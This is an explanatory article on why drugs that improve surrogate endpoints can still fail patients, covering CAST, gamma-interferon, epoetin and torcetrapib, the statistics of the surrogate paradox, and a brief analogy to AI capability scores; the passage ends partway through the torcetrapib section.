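# Why torcetrapib, rosiglitazone and bevacizumab failed despite better surrogate measures, and what this implies for AI capability scores

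## Surrogate endpoints and the ways they can fail

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome that matters, such as cholesterol level in place of heart attacks. Surrogates let researchers test drugs sooner and on fewer patients, but some drugs have improved the surrogate while patients did no better or died in greater numbers. A similar doubt applies to capability scores, which are AI models' results on tests of what they can do, because people often use them to predict what will happen when the models are put into use.

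The best-known medical case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors therefore prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, before anyone knew whether this prevented any deaths. Over a quarter of a million Americans a year received encainide or flecainide, two of these drugs, according to *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012).

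CAST tested whether it did. The investigators first gave each patient one of three drugs and recorded the heartbeat with a portable monitor. Extra beats subsided in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (*Preliminary report*, 1989), and only those 1,727 were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved in every patient whose survival the trial compared. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 assigned to placebo, according to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

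The investigators had by then stopped that part of the trial. At one year, 95% of the placebo patients and 90% of the treated patients were still alive, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). Fleming and Powers write that the drugs tripled the death rate, and others have repeated that figure. But the final count gives a factor of about 2.4, which is still a serious harm from a treatment that many people were taking as a precaution.

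### Why trials use quicker measurements

A clinical outcome directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. Examples include death, a stroke, a painful fracture and the loss of the ability to walk. A surrogate endpoint stands in for such an outcome. ACRP's *Surrogate Endpoint* reproduces the entry on surrogates from the joint glossary of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health. According to that entry, a surrogate does not itself measure the benefit of interest, but there is some scientific evidence for expecting it to predict that benefit or a harm.

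The FDA grants full approval based on a surrogate that is known to predict clinical benefit. For serious diseases that lack good treatments, it can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. It has approved more than 300 drugs this way, according to *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* (2026).

All of this takes place in randomised trials, which assign patients to one treatment or another by chance. The groups therefore differ at the start only by luck, in age, severity of disease and everything nobody thought to record. If enough patients take part, a clear difference in outcomes is then an effect of the treatment. Without random assignment, a comparison of patients who took encainide with patients who did not would also have reflected any existing differences between people who were prescribed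 the drug and people who were not.

Trials often report their results as a hazard ratio, the rate of an event in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. A hazard ratio of 1 means no difference, 0.8 means events occur at four-fifths of the control group's rate, and anything above 1 means more events with treatment. The relative risk is similar but compares only the shares of patients who have had the event by the end of follow-up. The hazard ratio also accounts for when each event happened, so it suits trials that follow some patients for longer than others. The CAST investigators' early figure of 2.5 for deaths from any cause was a relative risk, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 1.6 to 4.5.

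Clinical outcomes are expensive to measure because they are rare and slow to appear. In the CAST placebo group, 3.5% of patients died over ten months. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial of a drug that cut that rate by a fifth would need almost 10,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the same drug shifted a blood measurement by half a standard deviation, about 63 patients in each group would be enough, because every patient yields a reading but only a few die. *Utilizing surrogate endpoints in clinical research* (2026) adds ethical constraints and long follow-up to the reasons. Some diseases are also too rare for a trial with 20,000 patients.

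Surrogates have spread well beyond the emergencies for which regulators first accepted them. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (2025) cites reviews finding that more than half of all FDA and European Medicines Agency approvals rest on them. In focus groups for *Surrogate endpoints in cost-effectiveness analysis for use in health technology assessment* (2026), staff of the agencies that advise public payers on new treatments reported a similar share for their own assessments. Some did not at first think of progression-free survival, the time from entering a trial until the cancer grows or the patient dies, as a surrogate. Cardiology moved away from surrogates for a while. Within a few years of CAST, large trials measuring patient outcomes had become the norm there, according to a 2010 Institute of Medicine report, while fields without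 the money for such trials kept arguing for surrogates.

Fleming and Powers sort the measures used in trials into four levels, from highest to lowest: clinical outcomes, validated surrogates, surrogates that are reasonably likely to predict benefit, and measures that merely reflect biological activity. HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, reflects average blood sugar over about three months. It is a validated surrogate only for damage to small blood vessels in type 2 diabetes, not for heart attacks. Large effects on progression-free survival are one level lower, and only for some solid tumours. Even a validated surrogate is valid only if the drug does no serious harm by some other route, and the surrogate itself cannot reveal such harm.

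### Four diagrams of failure

*Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996), by the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets, uses four diagrams to show the ways a surrogate can fail. In each, arrows run from the disease to the outcome, but the surrogate is in a different place or the drug acts at a different point. An arrow stands for causation, and a chain of arrows that leads to the outcome is a causal path. Fleming later explained the four diagrams with examples in a talk recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011).

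In diagram A, the surrogate is not on the causal path to the outcome. Fleming and Powers give the example of pregnant women with HIV. The virus depletes CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and women with low CD4 counts are much more likely to pass the infection to their children. But the amount of virus in the mother's blood drives both the low count and the infection of the child. Giving her interleukin-2, a protein that raises the CD4 count, late in pregnancy would not reduce the virus, so the child's risk would stay the same. Fleming and Powers infer this from the mechanism and cite no trial of interleukin-2 for this purpose, so the example is better treated as an argument than as a result.

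Cancer markers such as prostate-specific antigen have the same structure. The mass of tumour both raises the marker and kills the patient, and a drug could lower the marker without affecting the tumour. CD4 counts and tumour markers are still useful for diagnosing a disease or judging how far it has progressed, because those tasks need only a correlation. They can mislead when someone assumes that changing the marker will change the patient's outcome.

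The mistake is easy to make because the correlation can look like evidence of a treatment effect. Fleming and DeMets summed up the problem as "a correlate does not a surrogate make". For example, patients whose tumours shrink on a drug tend to live longer than patients whose tumours do not. The shrinkage may have lengthened their lives, or the drug may have shrunk tumours mainly in patients with stronger immune systems, who would have outlived the others anyway. Comparing responders with non-responders cannot show which explanation is right, because the trial did not randomly assign patients to respond.

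In diagram B the surrogate does lie on a causal path, but the disease has several paths and the drug affects only that one, so the surrogate overstates the benefit. If that path accounted for a third of the deaths, a drug that blocked it completely could prevent at most a third of them. Fleming and Powers give the example of a Swedish trial of two whooping-cough vaccines. The Aventis Pasteur vaccine cut cases by 85% and the SmithKline Beecham vaccine by 58%, yet the SmithKline Beecham vaccine produced stronger antibody responses on two leading laboratory measures. The Aventis Pasteur vaccine most likely did better because it contained additional bacterial proteins and provoked immune responses to them that the two antibody tests did not cover, although its antibodies may also have lasted longer.

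Diagram C shows the opposite error, in which a trial that relied on the surrogate would reject a good treatment because the drug helps by a path that bypasses the surrogate, or changes the surrogate too little for the test to detect. This nearly happened with chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder in which white blood cells engulf microbes but cannot make enough superoxide, an oxygen compound that helps to kill them. Patients get repeated severe infections. Laboratory work suggested that gamma-interferon, a signalling protein of the immune system, might partly correct the defect. Fleming recalled that the researchers had planned to measure how well patients' cells killed bacteria, because they did not want to give half of the children placebo injections three times a week. They later worried that this measure might mislead them, and ran a longer trial that counted infections.

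In *A controlled trial of interferon gamma to prevent infection* (1991), the International Chronic Granulomatous Disease Cooperative Study Group reported serious infections in 14 of 63 patients on gamma-interferon and 30 of 65 on placebo. Superoxide production did not change significantly, and Fleming and Powers report that the investigators also detected no effect on bacterial killing. The drug would have appeared useless if judged by either laboratory measure.

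Later work has made it clearer why the two measures missed the benefit. Ambruso, Briones and colleagues (2025), in *Interferon-gamma 1b-induced gene expression alters neutrophil function*, compared white cells from nine patients off the drug and after four doses of it. Cells from six of the nine killed more bacteria on the drug. Superoxide could not explain the improvement, because cells from only three patients made even minimal amounts, and superoxide bore no relation to killing. The researchers did find more nitric oxide, another compound that kills microbes. If they are right, gamma-interferon works in these patients mainly by increasing bacterial killing through some means other than superoxide, and the older killing tests were not sensitive enough to detect the change. The study was small, though, and Ambruso and colleagues concede that a more sensitive test might have found traces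 of superoxide that theirs missed.

In diagram D, the drug changes the outcome through mechanisms unrelated to the disease. The surrogate may be on the causal path, and the drug may improve it as intended, but the drug also helps or harms the patient by another route. Fleming puts CAST in this category, along with milrinone and flosequinan, which improved the heart's pumping but raised death rates.

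The CAST investigators could not establish how encainide and flecainide killed patients, so Fleming's classification of the trial is an inference, though a strong one. If the extra beats had been only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have had no effect, and the two groups would have died at the same rate. The 37 excess deaths mean that the drugs must have done harm in some way. Because the trial measured only the drugs' net effect, it can't show whether suppressing the beats also did some good, and so whether they were a useful surrogate.

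In both the gamma-interferon trial, where patients benefited, and CAST, where patients died, the drug had an unmeasured pathway, a route to the outcome that bypassed the surrogate. Statisticians have since worked out formal conditions that explain how a surrogate can correlate with the outcome in both groups of a trial and still indicate the wrong direction for the drug's effect.

Even when the surrogate sits on the one path that matters and the drug has no other effects, researchers still have to know how large a change is enough and how long it must last. Fleming and Powers give the example of two drugs that dissolve the clot in a heart attack. In an early trial, reteplase restored full blood flow within 60 minutes in 51% of patients, against 37% for the older alteplase, and it was still ahead at 90 minutes. In a later trial with 15,000 patients, however, 7.43% of those on reteplase died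 within 30 days, against 7.22% of those on alteplase.

Researchers later noticed that reteplase had been behind at 30 minutes in the early trial, with 27% against 39%. Perhaps the first half hour matters more than the second. That explanation came after the fact, and the gap in deaths is small enough to be due to chance, but the advantage expected from the blood-flow readings did not appear. The same problem of size and duration arises with antibiotics. A drug can reduce resistant gut bacteria below the level a test detects without eliminating them, and the patient may still develop a bloodstream infection.

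### What "off-target" can mean

Fleming and Powers attribute many failures, including CAST, to "off-target effects". *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) uses the same label for a causal arrow from the drug to survival that bypasses the surrogate. This shorthand is reasonable for a statistician, since any such effect makes the surrogate unreliable, whatever the chemistry behind it. But it doesn't distinguish harm from acting on the drug's intended target from harm specific to the molecule, which is what someone deciding whether to develop another drug of the same kind most needs to know.

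Strictly speaking, an off-target effect occurs when a drug acts on a molecule other than the one it was designed to hit. Few drugs bind to only one protein in the body. Because the harm comes from the particular compound, chemists may be able to avoid it by designing another that hits the intended molecule but not the unintended one. The idea behind the drug, and the surrogate that goes with it, may still be sound if the first compound fails.

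An on-target side effect comes from the drug acting on its intended target, often because that target does a different job in another tissue. A purer compound wouldn't prevent the side effect, and might make it worse by hitting the target harder. Every drug that works through that target is likely to carry the risk unless chemists can confine the drug to one tissue or find a dose that separates the good effect from the bad. The deaths in CAST, the most famous "off-target" failure, may have been on-target in the pharmacologist's sense. Encainide and flecainide calm the heart by blocking sodium channels, the pores that carry the electrical signal through heart muscle, and a common explanation of the deaths is that the same blockade sets off lethal rhythms in muscle that is short of blood.

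Fleming and Powers use the term "off target" most loosely for ACCORD, a trial of intensive blood-sugar control in type 2 diabetes in which more patients died under the intensive strategy. They list hypoglycaemia (blood sugar that is too low) among the possible "off target" reasons for this, although that harm would come from taking the intended effect too far.

A surrogate can also fail because it never caused the outcome, even if the drug has no side effects. Even if interleukin-2 were perfectly safe and selective, using it to raise a mother's CD4 count would not protect her child. The trial results can look much the same as when a side effect cancels a real benefit, since in both cases the surrogate improves and the patients do not. Researchers may therefore blame a hidden harm when the drug had no benefit to begin with. In that case, a cleaner drug for the same target will fail too, unless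 it happens to help by another route.

Researchers can rarely distinguish these explanations from a single trial because, as Fleming said, a trial shows only the net effect. They need evidence from outside the trial. They can look for the second molecule in the laboratory, test other drugs that share the target but not the suspected side effect, or check whether people whose genes give them a better surrogate reading from birth have less of the disease.

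Researchers have since gathered this kind of evidence on three drugs that improved their surrogates as planned. Torcetrapib, which blocks cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP), raised HDL cholesterol, higher levels of which are associated with a lower risk of heart disease, but more patients died with the drug than without it. Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, lowered HbA1c but caused heart failure in some patients. Bevacizumab, an antibody that hinders the growth of new blood vessels in tumours, lengthened progression-free survival in advanced breast cancer but not overall survival, the time from entering a trial until death from any cause.

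## How a treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome

Whether patients gain from a drug that improves its surrogate depends on how much the surrogate itself matters to them and on what else the drug does. The drug's total effect on the outcome is a sum:

*total effect = (effect on the surrogate × effect of the surrogate on the outcome) + effects by unmeasured pathways*

A trial that follows patients long enough measures the drug's effect on the surrogate and its total effect on the outcome, but not how much the surrogate affects the outcome or how much the drug affects it in other ways.

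A drug's effects through different routes are easiest to add as logarithms, because hazard ratios multiply. If a drug multiplies the death rate by 0.8 through one route and by 1.5 through another, the overall hazard ratio is 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2. Taking natural logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. On the log scale, zero means no effect, negative numbers mean fewer events and positive numbers mean more.

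### A worked example

Suppose a drug raises a surrogate, a blood measurement, by 2 units, and each unit lowers the log hazard of death by 0.10. This lowers the log hazard by 0.20, which alone would give a hazard ratio of about 0.82. But the drug also does harm through an unmeasured pathway, which raises the log hazard by 0.35. The net effect is +0.15, a hazard ratio of about 1.16. Patients on the drug die at a rate about 16% higher than patients on placebo, even though the change in the surrogate lowered their risk.

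If the blood measurement has no effect on survival, changing it does not offset any of the drug's harm of 0.35. The table shows the worked example, this case and three others. The drug raises the surrogate by 2 units in every case.

| Effect of each unit of the surrogate on the log hazard | Effect by unmeasured pathways | Net effect | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | +0.35 | +0.15 | 1.16 |
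| 0 | +0.35 | +0.35 | 1.42 |
| −0.10 | +0.20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | +0.15 | +0.15 | 1.16 |

If a drug improves a surrogate but the trial finds a hazard ratio of 1.00, the surrogate could be useful and a side effect could have cancelled its benefit, or the surrogate could be useless and the drug harmless. A hazard ratio of 1.16 is similarly ambiguous. Enrolling more patients would give a more precise estimate of the net effect, but it would not separate the benefit of improving the surrogate from the harm of side effects.

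A compound that raised the surrogate by the same 2 units without off-target effects would have a hazard ratio of 0.82 if raising the surrogate lowers risk, but 1.00 if it has no effect on risk.

### The Prentice criteria

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard for deciding when a surrogate can replace an outcome. Textbooks usually break it into four criteria:

- The treatment changes the surrogate.
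- The treatment changes the outcome.
- The surrogate correlates with the outcome.
- The surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment. Among patients with the same surrogate reading, those on the drug and those on the control do equally well.

The last criterion is the demanding one. In terms of the sum above, the effects by unmeasured pathways have to come to zero.

Researchers often check it by estimating the treatment effect with and without adjusting for the surrogate, then calculating the proportion of the effect that the surrogate explains. This "proportion" can fall outside the range 0–100%. In the first row of the table, the surrogate accounts for −0.20 of a net effect of +0.15, which is −133%.

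A treatment's extra effects may also add up to zero because a large benefit and a large harm cancel. In the talk that the Institute of Medicine published, Fleming imagined a diabetes drug that cuts heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20%, exactly as its effect on HbA1c predicts. The drug might still have an extra benefit and an extra harm of equal size, and researchers would see only the net effect. HbA1c would look like a valid surrogate for this drug, but it could then mislead them about a second drug with the harm but not the benefit.

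*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* traces a further weakness of the adjustment to common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but treated and untreated patients who have the same surrogate reading after treatment may still differ. If frail patients tend to have low readings, a treated patient with a middling reading may be a frail one whose reading the drug raised, while an untreated patient with the same reading was sturdier to begin with.

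Suppose each unit of frailty lowers the surrogate by 1 unit and raises the log hazard by 0.10, and the surrogate has no effect on survival. A drug raises the surrogate by 2 units and separately lowers the log hazard by 0.20 through an unmeasured pathway. At any given surrogate reading, the treated patients are 2 units frailer than the untreated ones, which raises their log hazard by 0.20, and the drug's separate effect lowers it by the same amount. The two groups therefore do equally well at every reading. All four criteria hold, and the surrogate appears to explain the entire benefit although it contributed nothing. An exact match would be a coincidence, but in a trial of ordinary size a rough match would look the same.

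### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, called the worst case the surrogate paradox. The treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate, and the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome, but the treatment has a negative effect on the outcome. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet several of the formal definitions statisticians had proposed. The direction of the first two effects is therefore not enough to predict the direction of the third. Later authors often use a looser definition, which requires only that a better surrogate be associated with a better outcome, not that it cause one. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this definition and gives the heart-rhythm drugs as its example.

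The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three ways the paradox can arise in 2013. In one, the treatment also harms the outcome without acting through the surrogate, and this harm outweighs the benefit of improving the surrogate, as in the first row of the table.

Confounding is another way this can happen, because a common cause of the surrogate and the outcome can make the surrogate look protective when it isn't. Suppose that, because of frailty, each extra unit of the surrogate appears to lower the log hazard by 0.10 but actually raises it by 0.05. A drug that raises the surrogate by 2 units and has no other effect then has a hazard ratio of about 1.11, whereas we would have predicted 0.82 from the correlation among patients.

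In the remaining route, the drug improves the surrogate in some patients, but a better surrogate helps different patients. This can happen without a side effect or confounding. Suppose the drug raises the surrogate by 4 units in half the patients and not at all in the other half, so the average rise is 2 units. Each unit raises the log hazard by 0.05 in the patients who respond, but would lower it by 0.25 in the others. The average effect of a unit on the log hazard is then −0.10, as in the worked example, and multiplying the two averages predicts that the drug will lower the log hazard by 0.20. But the drug actually raises it by 0.20 in the patients who respond and has no effect on the rest.

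The simple sum assumed that a unit of change in the surrogate benefits every patient equally. If the benefit varies, the product of the averages omits the covariance between how much the drug changes each patient's surrogate and how much that patient benefits per unit of change. No trial can observe this covariance directly, because no patient takes both the drug and the placebo over the same period.

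### Conditions that rule the paradox out

Statisticians have looked for conditions under which the paradox cannot occur. The best known are three that Wang and Taylor gave in 2002. If high values of both the surrogate and the outcome are good, they are:

- The average outcome among treated patients rises, or at least does not fall, as the surrogate reading rises.
- The drug shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upward, so that for any threshold at least as many treated as untreated patients exceed it.
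- At every surrogate reading, treated patients do at least as well on average as untreated patients.

The proof turns the control group's average outcome into the treated group's in two steps. The first gives each control patient the average outcome of treated patients with the same surrogate reading. This cannot lower the average, because treated patients do at least as well as control patients at every reading. The second replaces the control group's readings with the treated group's. This cannot lower the average either, because the readings move up and higher readings go with better outcomes. The average is now the treated group's, so the treatment cannot have made patients worse off overall.

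In the worked example with a hazard ratio of 1.16, the condition about equal readings fails. If nothing else affects both the surrogate and survival, treated patients have a log hazard 0.35 higher than untreated patients with the same reading. But a drug can fail this condition without being harmful. If the unmeasured harm were 0.05 instead of 0.35, the drug would lower the log hazard by 0.15 overall.

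A trial that measures only the surrogate can show whether the drug shifted the surrogate upward. The other two conditions concern outcomes, so researchers can check them only in an earlier study that recorded outcomes. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that researchers can test using only observed data, but those data must include the outcome. Once a study has measured the outcome, researchers don't need the conditions, because the result already shows whether the treatment helped or harmed. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, therefore call it "arguably, irrelevant" whether the conditions hold in the study that validated the surrogate. Conditions that held in that study protect patients in a new trial only if the relation between surrogate and outcome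 has stayed the same, and a different population or a different way of giving the treatment can change it.

### Epoetin and the difference between patients and trials

Kidney disease provided a test of whether a correlation among patients predicts the effect of a treatment. Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, so most patients on dialysis are anaemic. Epoetin, a manufactured version of the hormone, raises the haematocrit, the share of blood volume that red cells take up. In the 1990s the usual doses only partly corrected the anaemia. The Normal Hematocrit Trial tested whether full correction would be better in more than 1,200 haemodialysis patients with heart disease. One group received enough epoetin to reach a haematocrit of about 42%, and the other received enough to stay at about 30%.

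Within both groups, each 10-point rise in haematocrit was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. The higher dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points compared with the standard dose, which, Fleming explained in his talk, should have meant at least 25% fewer deaths. Instead, the death rate was about 30% higher. The investigators had planned to follow patients for three years but stopped early over safety concerns, after a median follow-up of 14 months, according to Relias Media's *Normal vs. Low Hematocrit Values in Patients with Cardiac Disease*. By then, 183 patients in the high-haematocrit group had died, compared with 150 in the other.

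In the original 1998 report, the harm looked as if it could be due to chance. The risk ratio for death or heart attack was 1.3, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.9. Coyne (2012), in *The health-related quality of life was not improved by targeting higher hemoglobin*, checked the trial report in the FDA's files and found that this was a 99.92% interval, far wider than the usual 95% interval, which ran from 1.06 to 1.56. For death alone, the risk ratio was 1.27, with an interval from 1.04 to 1.54. Patients in the group with the higher target also had more blood clots and hospital stays.

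The 1998 report repeated the error of relying on correlations among patients when it stated that those who reached higher haemoglobin levels had better quality-of-life scores. Coyne found that physical function had not improved in the group randomly assigned to the higher target. Later trials confirmed the harm. *The normal hematocrit cardiac trial revisited* (2009) pooled the results with those of eight more trials and found more clotting events and more deaths with the higher targets.

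The size of the unmeasured harm depends on why patients with higher haematocrits died less often. If higher haematocrit itself reduced deaths, raising it should have multiplied the death rate by about 0.75, so some other effect of the treatment must have multiplied the rate by about 1.7 to produce the 1.27 seen in the trial. If the correlation arose only because sicker patients had lower haematocrits, a harmful effect that multiplied the death rate by 1.27 would be enough. The second explanation is plausible because very ill patients often respond poorly to epoetin, but the trial results are consistent with both.

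Fleming attributed the excess deaths to "off-target effects", probably blood clots in part. Strictly speaking, that label may be wrong, because more red cells make blood thicker, and some of the harm may have come from the high haematocrit itself rather than from the drug's other effects. In that case the surrogate did affect the outcome, but beyond some level, raising it further harmed patients. Fleming also listed haematocrit as a case in which "more isn't always better". A single estimate of the effect of each unit of haematocrit would then be wrong at high levels, however carefully researchers had measured the effect at lower ones.

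### Surrogacy across trials

Comparing trials of different drugs can separate the surrogate's effect from unmeasured harm, which a single trial cannot do. Suppose a second hypothetical drug has the same unmeasured harm as the first, 0.35, but raises the surrogate by 4 units instead of 2. Its net effect on the log hazard is −0.05, compared with +0.15 for the first drug. The two extra units therefore lowered the log hazard by 0.20, or 0.10 per unit. Subtracting one result from the other removes the unmeasured harm only because it is the same for both drugs.

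Researchers with data from many trials can plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other. If the points lie close to a line, a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome, which is called trial-level surrogacy. AI test scores would need the same property before they could stand in for real-world results. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) credits Buyse and colleagues (2000) with separating this from individual-level surrogacy, in which patients with better surrogate readings have better outcomes. Haematocrit correlated with survival among individual patients, but raising it did not reduce deaths.

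Recurrence after colon cancer surgery is a surrogate that passed the trial-level test. Fleming described an analysis of 18 randomised trials in which treatments that delayed or reduced recurrence lengthened survival in proportion. He added that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least". Many of these patients die so soon after recurrence that using it as the endpoint saves only a little time.

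Even a well-fitting line leaves some scatter, so a small improvement in the surrogate may not reliably predict a benefit. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit on the outcome after allowing for the uncertainty. Suppose past trials suggest that each one-unit rise in the surrogate lowers the log hazard by 0.10, and that a new trial's result would usually fall within 0.25 of the prediction. A drug that raises the surrogate by 2 units has a predicted effect of −0.20, with a range from −0.45 to +0.05, so it might do harm. At 3 units the range is −0.55 to −0.05, and harm is unlikely. The threshold is 2.5 units, where the upper end of the range reaches zero.

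The appropriate range is a prediction interval, which covers the likely result of one new trial. A confidence interval for the average relation shrinks as trials are added, even if individual treatments still differ widely. Hughes and colleagues argue that prediction intervals suit surrogates better for this reason, since surrogates are meant to forecast the result of the next trial.

### From one drug class to the next

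A prediction interval reflects only the unmeasured effects of the drugs already tested. In the example above, past treatments stayed within 0.25 of the line. A drug from a new class with an unmeasured harm of 0.35 can raise the surrogate by 3 units, pass the threshold and still increase deaths, because −0.30 plus 0.35 is +0.05.

Even when treatment effects on the surrogate and on survival fall on a perfect line across trials, this does not prove that the surrogate affects survival. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* includes a diagram in which a treatment affects the two by independent routes. If every drug in a class has both effects, and the stronger drugs have more of each, their trial results will fall close to a line. The surrogate will then predict survival well for another drug in that class, but not for a drug that changes the surrogate and lacks the separate effect on survival.

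This is why Fleming and Powers consider a surrogate validated only "for a specific disease setting and class of interventions". Validation can fail to carry over to a new class. Researchers had studied progression-free survival mostly with chemotherapy before checkpoint inhibitors arrived. These drugs block signals that restrain the immune system, so that it can attack tumours. DeMets and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.42 between checkpoint inhibitors' effects on progression-free survival and on overall survival, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.81. The surrogate seems to miss some of these drugs' longer-term benefit, so someone relying on it could reject a drug that lengthens life.

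Fleming cited an analysis of 50 trials of early cholesterol treatments, including diets, resins and hormones. The treatments lowered LDL cholesterol by about 10% and reduced deaths from heart disease, but deaths from other causes rose and overall survival did not change. Statins later lowered LDL by about 30%, and for statins the size of the reduction did predict better survival. Fleming called it "bridging" when researchers take a surrogate that works for one treatment and apply it to another with a different mode of action, as they did with torcetrapib after statins.

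Fleming said that a surrogate is more credible when evidence from classes of treatment with different mechanisms agrees. Blood pressure has this kind of support from several classes of drug. But he also pointed out that lipids had seemed to have it too, until the torcetrapib results came in, so agreement across more classes makes such a failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Estimating the risk of a paradox

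In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) try to estimate the risk that a treatment harms patients in a new study that measured only the surrogate. They start with an older study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. From it they estimate two curves, one for treated and one for untreated patients, that give the average outcome at each surrogate reading. They then generate hundreds of random variations on these curves, apply each pair to the surrogate readings in the new study, and calculate what the treatment effect on the outcome would be. The "resilience probability" is the share of variations in which the treatment does harm, so a low value is reassuring despite the name.

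They tried this on two trials that compared three HIV drugs with two, using the change in CD4 count as the surrogate and the change in the amount of virus in the blood as the outcome. The resilience probability was 0.014, which suggests that harm was unlikely. But this result depends on settings the researchers chose for how far the curves could vary. When they allowed larger and smoother departures from the old curves, the results no longer suggested that harm was unlikely. The outcome was also a laboratory measurement rather than illness or death.

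Hsiao and Parast replace the arbitrary choice of settings with an estimate, from several completed trials, of how much the curves vary between studies. They applied this version to schizophrenia trials. It assumes that the new trial's curves come from the same family as the old ones, which is reasonable for another trial of a similar drug but comes close to assuming the conclusion when the drug has a new mechanism.

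Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment, so the data fit many accounts of whether the patients whose surrogates improve are the ones who benefit. Other methods usually rely on one convenient account. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead work out how useful the surrogate would be under the least favourable account they consider plausible, and choose the way of using it that does best in that case. If the data are consistent with the surrogate and the outcome moving in opposite directions, the surrogate's estimated usefulness shrinks toward zero.

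Because of this caution, the method sometimes discards a surrogate that would have predicted well. Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with kidney function, using the change at 18 months as a surrogate for the change at two years, so the surrogate is again very close to the outcome. The method allows patients in a new population to differ from those in the original trial, but it assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics would respond to the treatment in the same way. A new drug with its own side effect would violate that assumption.

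## Torcetrapib: harm through a pathway separate from cholesterol

Cholesterol does not dissolve in blood, so it travels in particles made of fat and protein. LDL particles carry it to the tissues, including the walls of arteries, where it helps form the plaques of atherosclerosis. HDL particles take cholesterol away from tissues, and people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib, a CETP inhibitor made by Pfizer, improved both surrogate measures by raising HDL and lowering LDL cholesterol.

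CETP is a blood protein that moves fats between these particles. It carries cholesteryl esters, a stored form of cholesterol, from HDL to LDL and to LDL's larger precursor, VLDL. It moves triglycerides, another kind of fat, in the opposite direction. Torcetrapib blocks this exchange by making CETP and HDL stick together in a stable complex (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019, *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*). The cholesterol that CETP would have removed stays in HDL and less reaches LDL, so HDL cholesterol rises and LDL cholesterol falls. The liver may also take up more LDL cholesterol from the blood (Rader, 2007, *Illuminating HDL*).

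The idea of blocking CETP came from the 1990 discovery in Japan of people whose mutations left them with no measurable CETP, very high HDL cholesterol and somewhat low LDL cholesterol. Blocking CETP reduced atherosclerosis in rabbits, though Armitage and colleagues mention that less favourable animal studies may have gone unpublished. In healthy volunteers, torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by up to 90% and lowered LDL cholesterol by up to 42%.

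### The ILLUMINATE trial

Pfizer paid for a trial, ILLUMINATE, to test whether these changes prevented heart attacks and strokes. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) summarises its design and results. The investigators enrolled 15,067 patients aged 45 to 75 who had cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. For the first four to ten weeks, patients received lifestyle advice and, if they needed it, enough of the statin atorvastatin to bring their LDL cholesterol below 100 mg/dL. The investigators then randomly assigned 7,533 patients to torcetrapib plus atorvastatin and 7,534 to atorvastatin plus placebo. They planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years.

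Pfizer stopped the trial on 2 December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days, because the independent safety board had found more deaths among patients on torcetrapib. A month earlier, the board had told the company there was no reason to stop, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). Pfizer also ended all its other torcetrapib trials and abandoned the drug.

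| | Torcetrapib plus atorvastatin | Atorvastatin alone |
|---|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol, change at 12 months | +34.2 mg/dL | +0.5 mg/dL |
| LDL cholesterol, change at 12 months | −21.5 mg/dL | +0.9 mg/dL |
| Systolic blood pressure, change at 12 months | +5.4 mm Hg | +0.9 mm Hg |
| Patients with a major cardiovascular event | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Deaths from any cause | 93 | 59 |
| Cardiovascular deaths | 49 | 35 |
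| Deaths from other causes | 40 | 20 |

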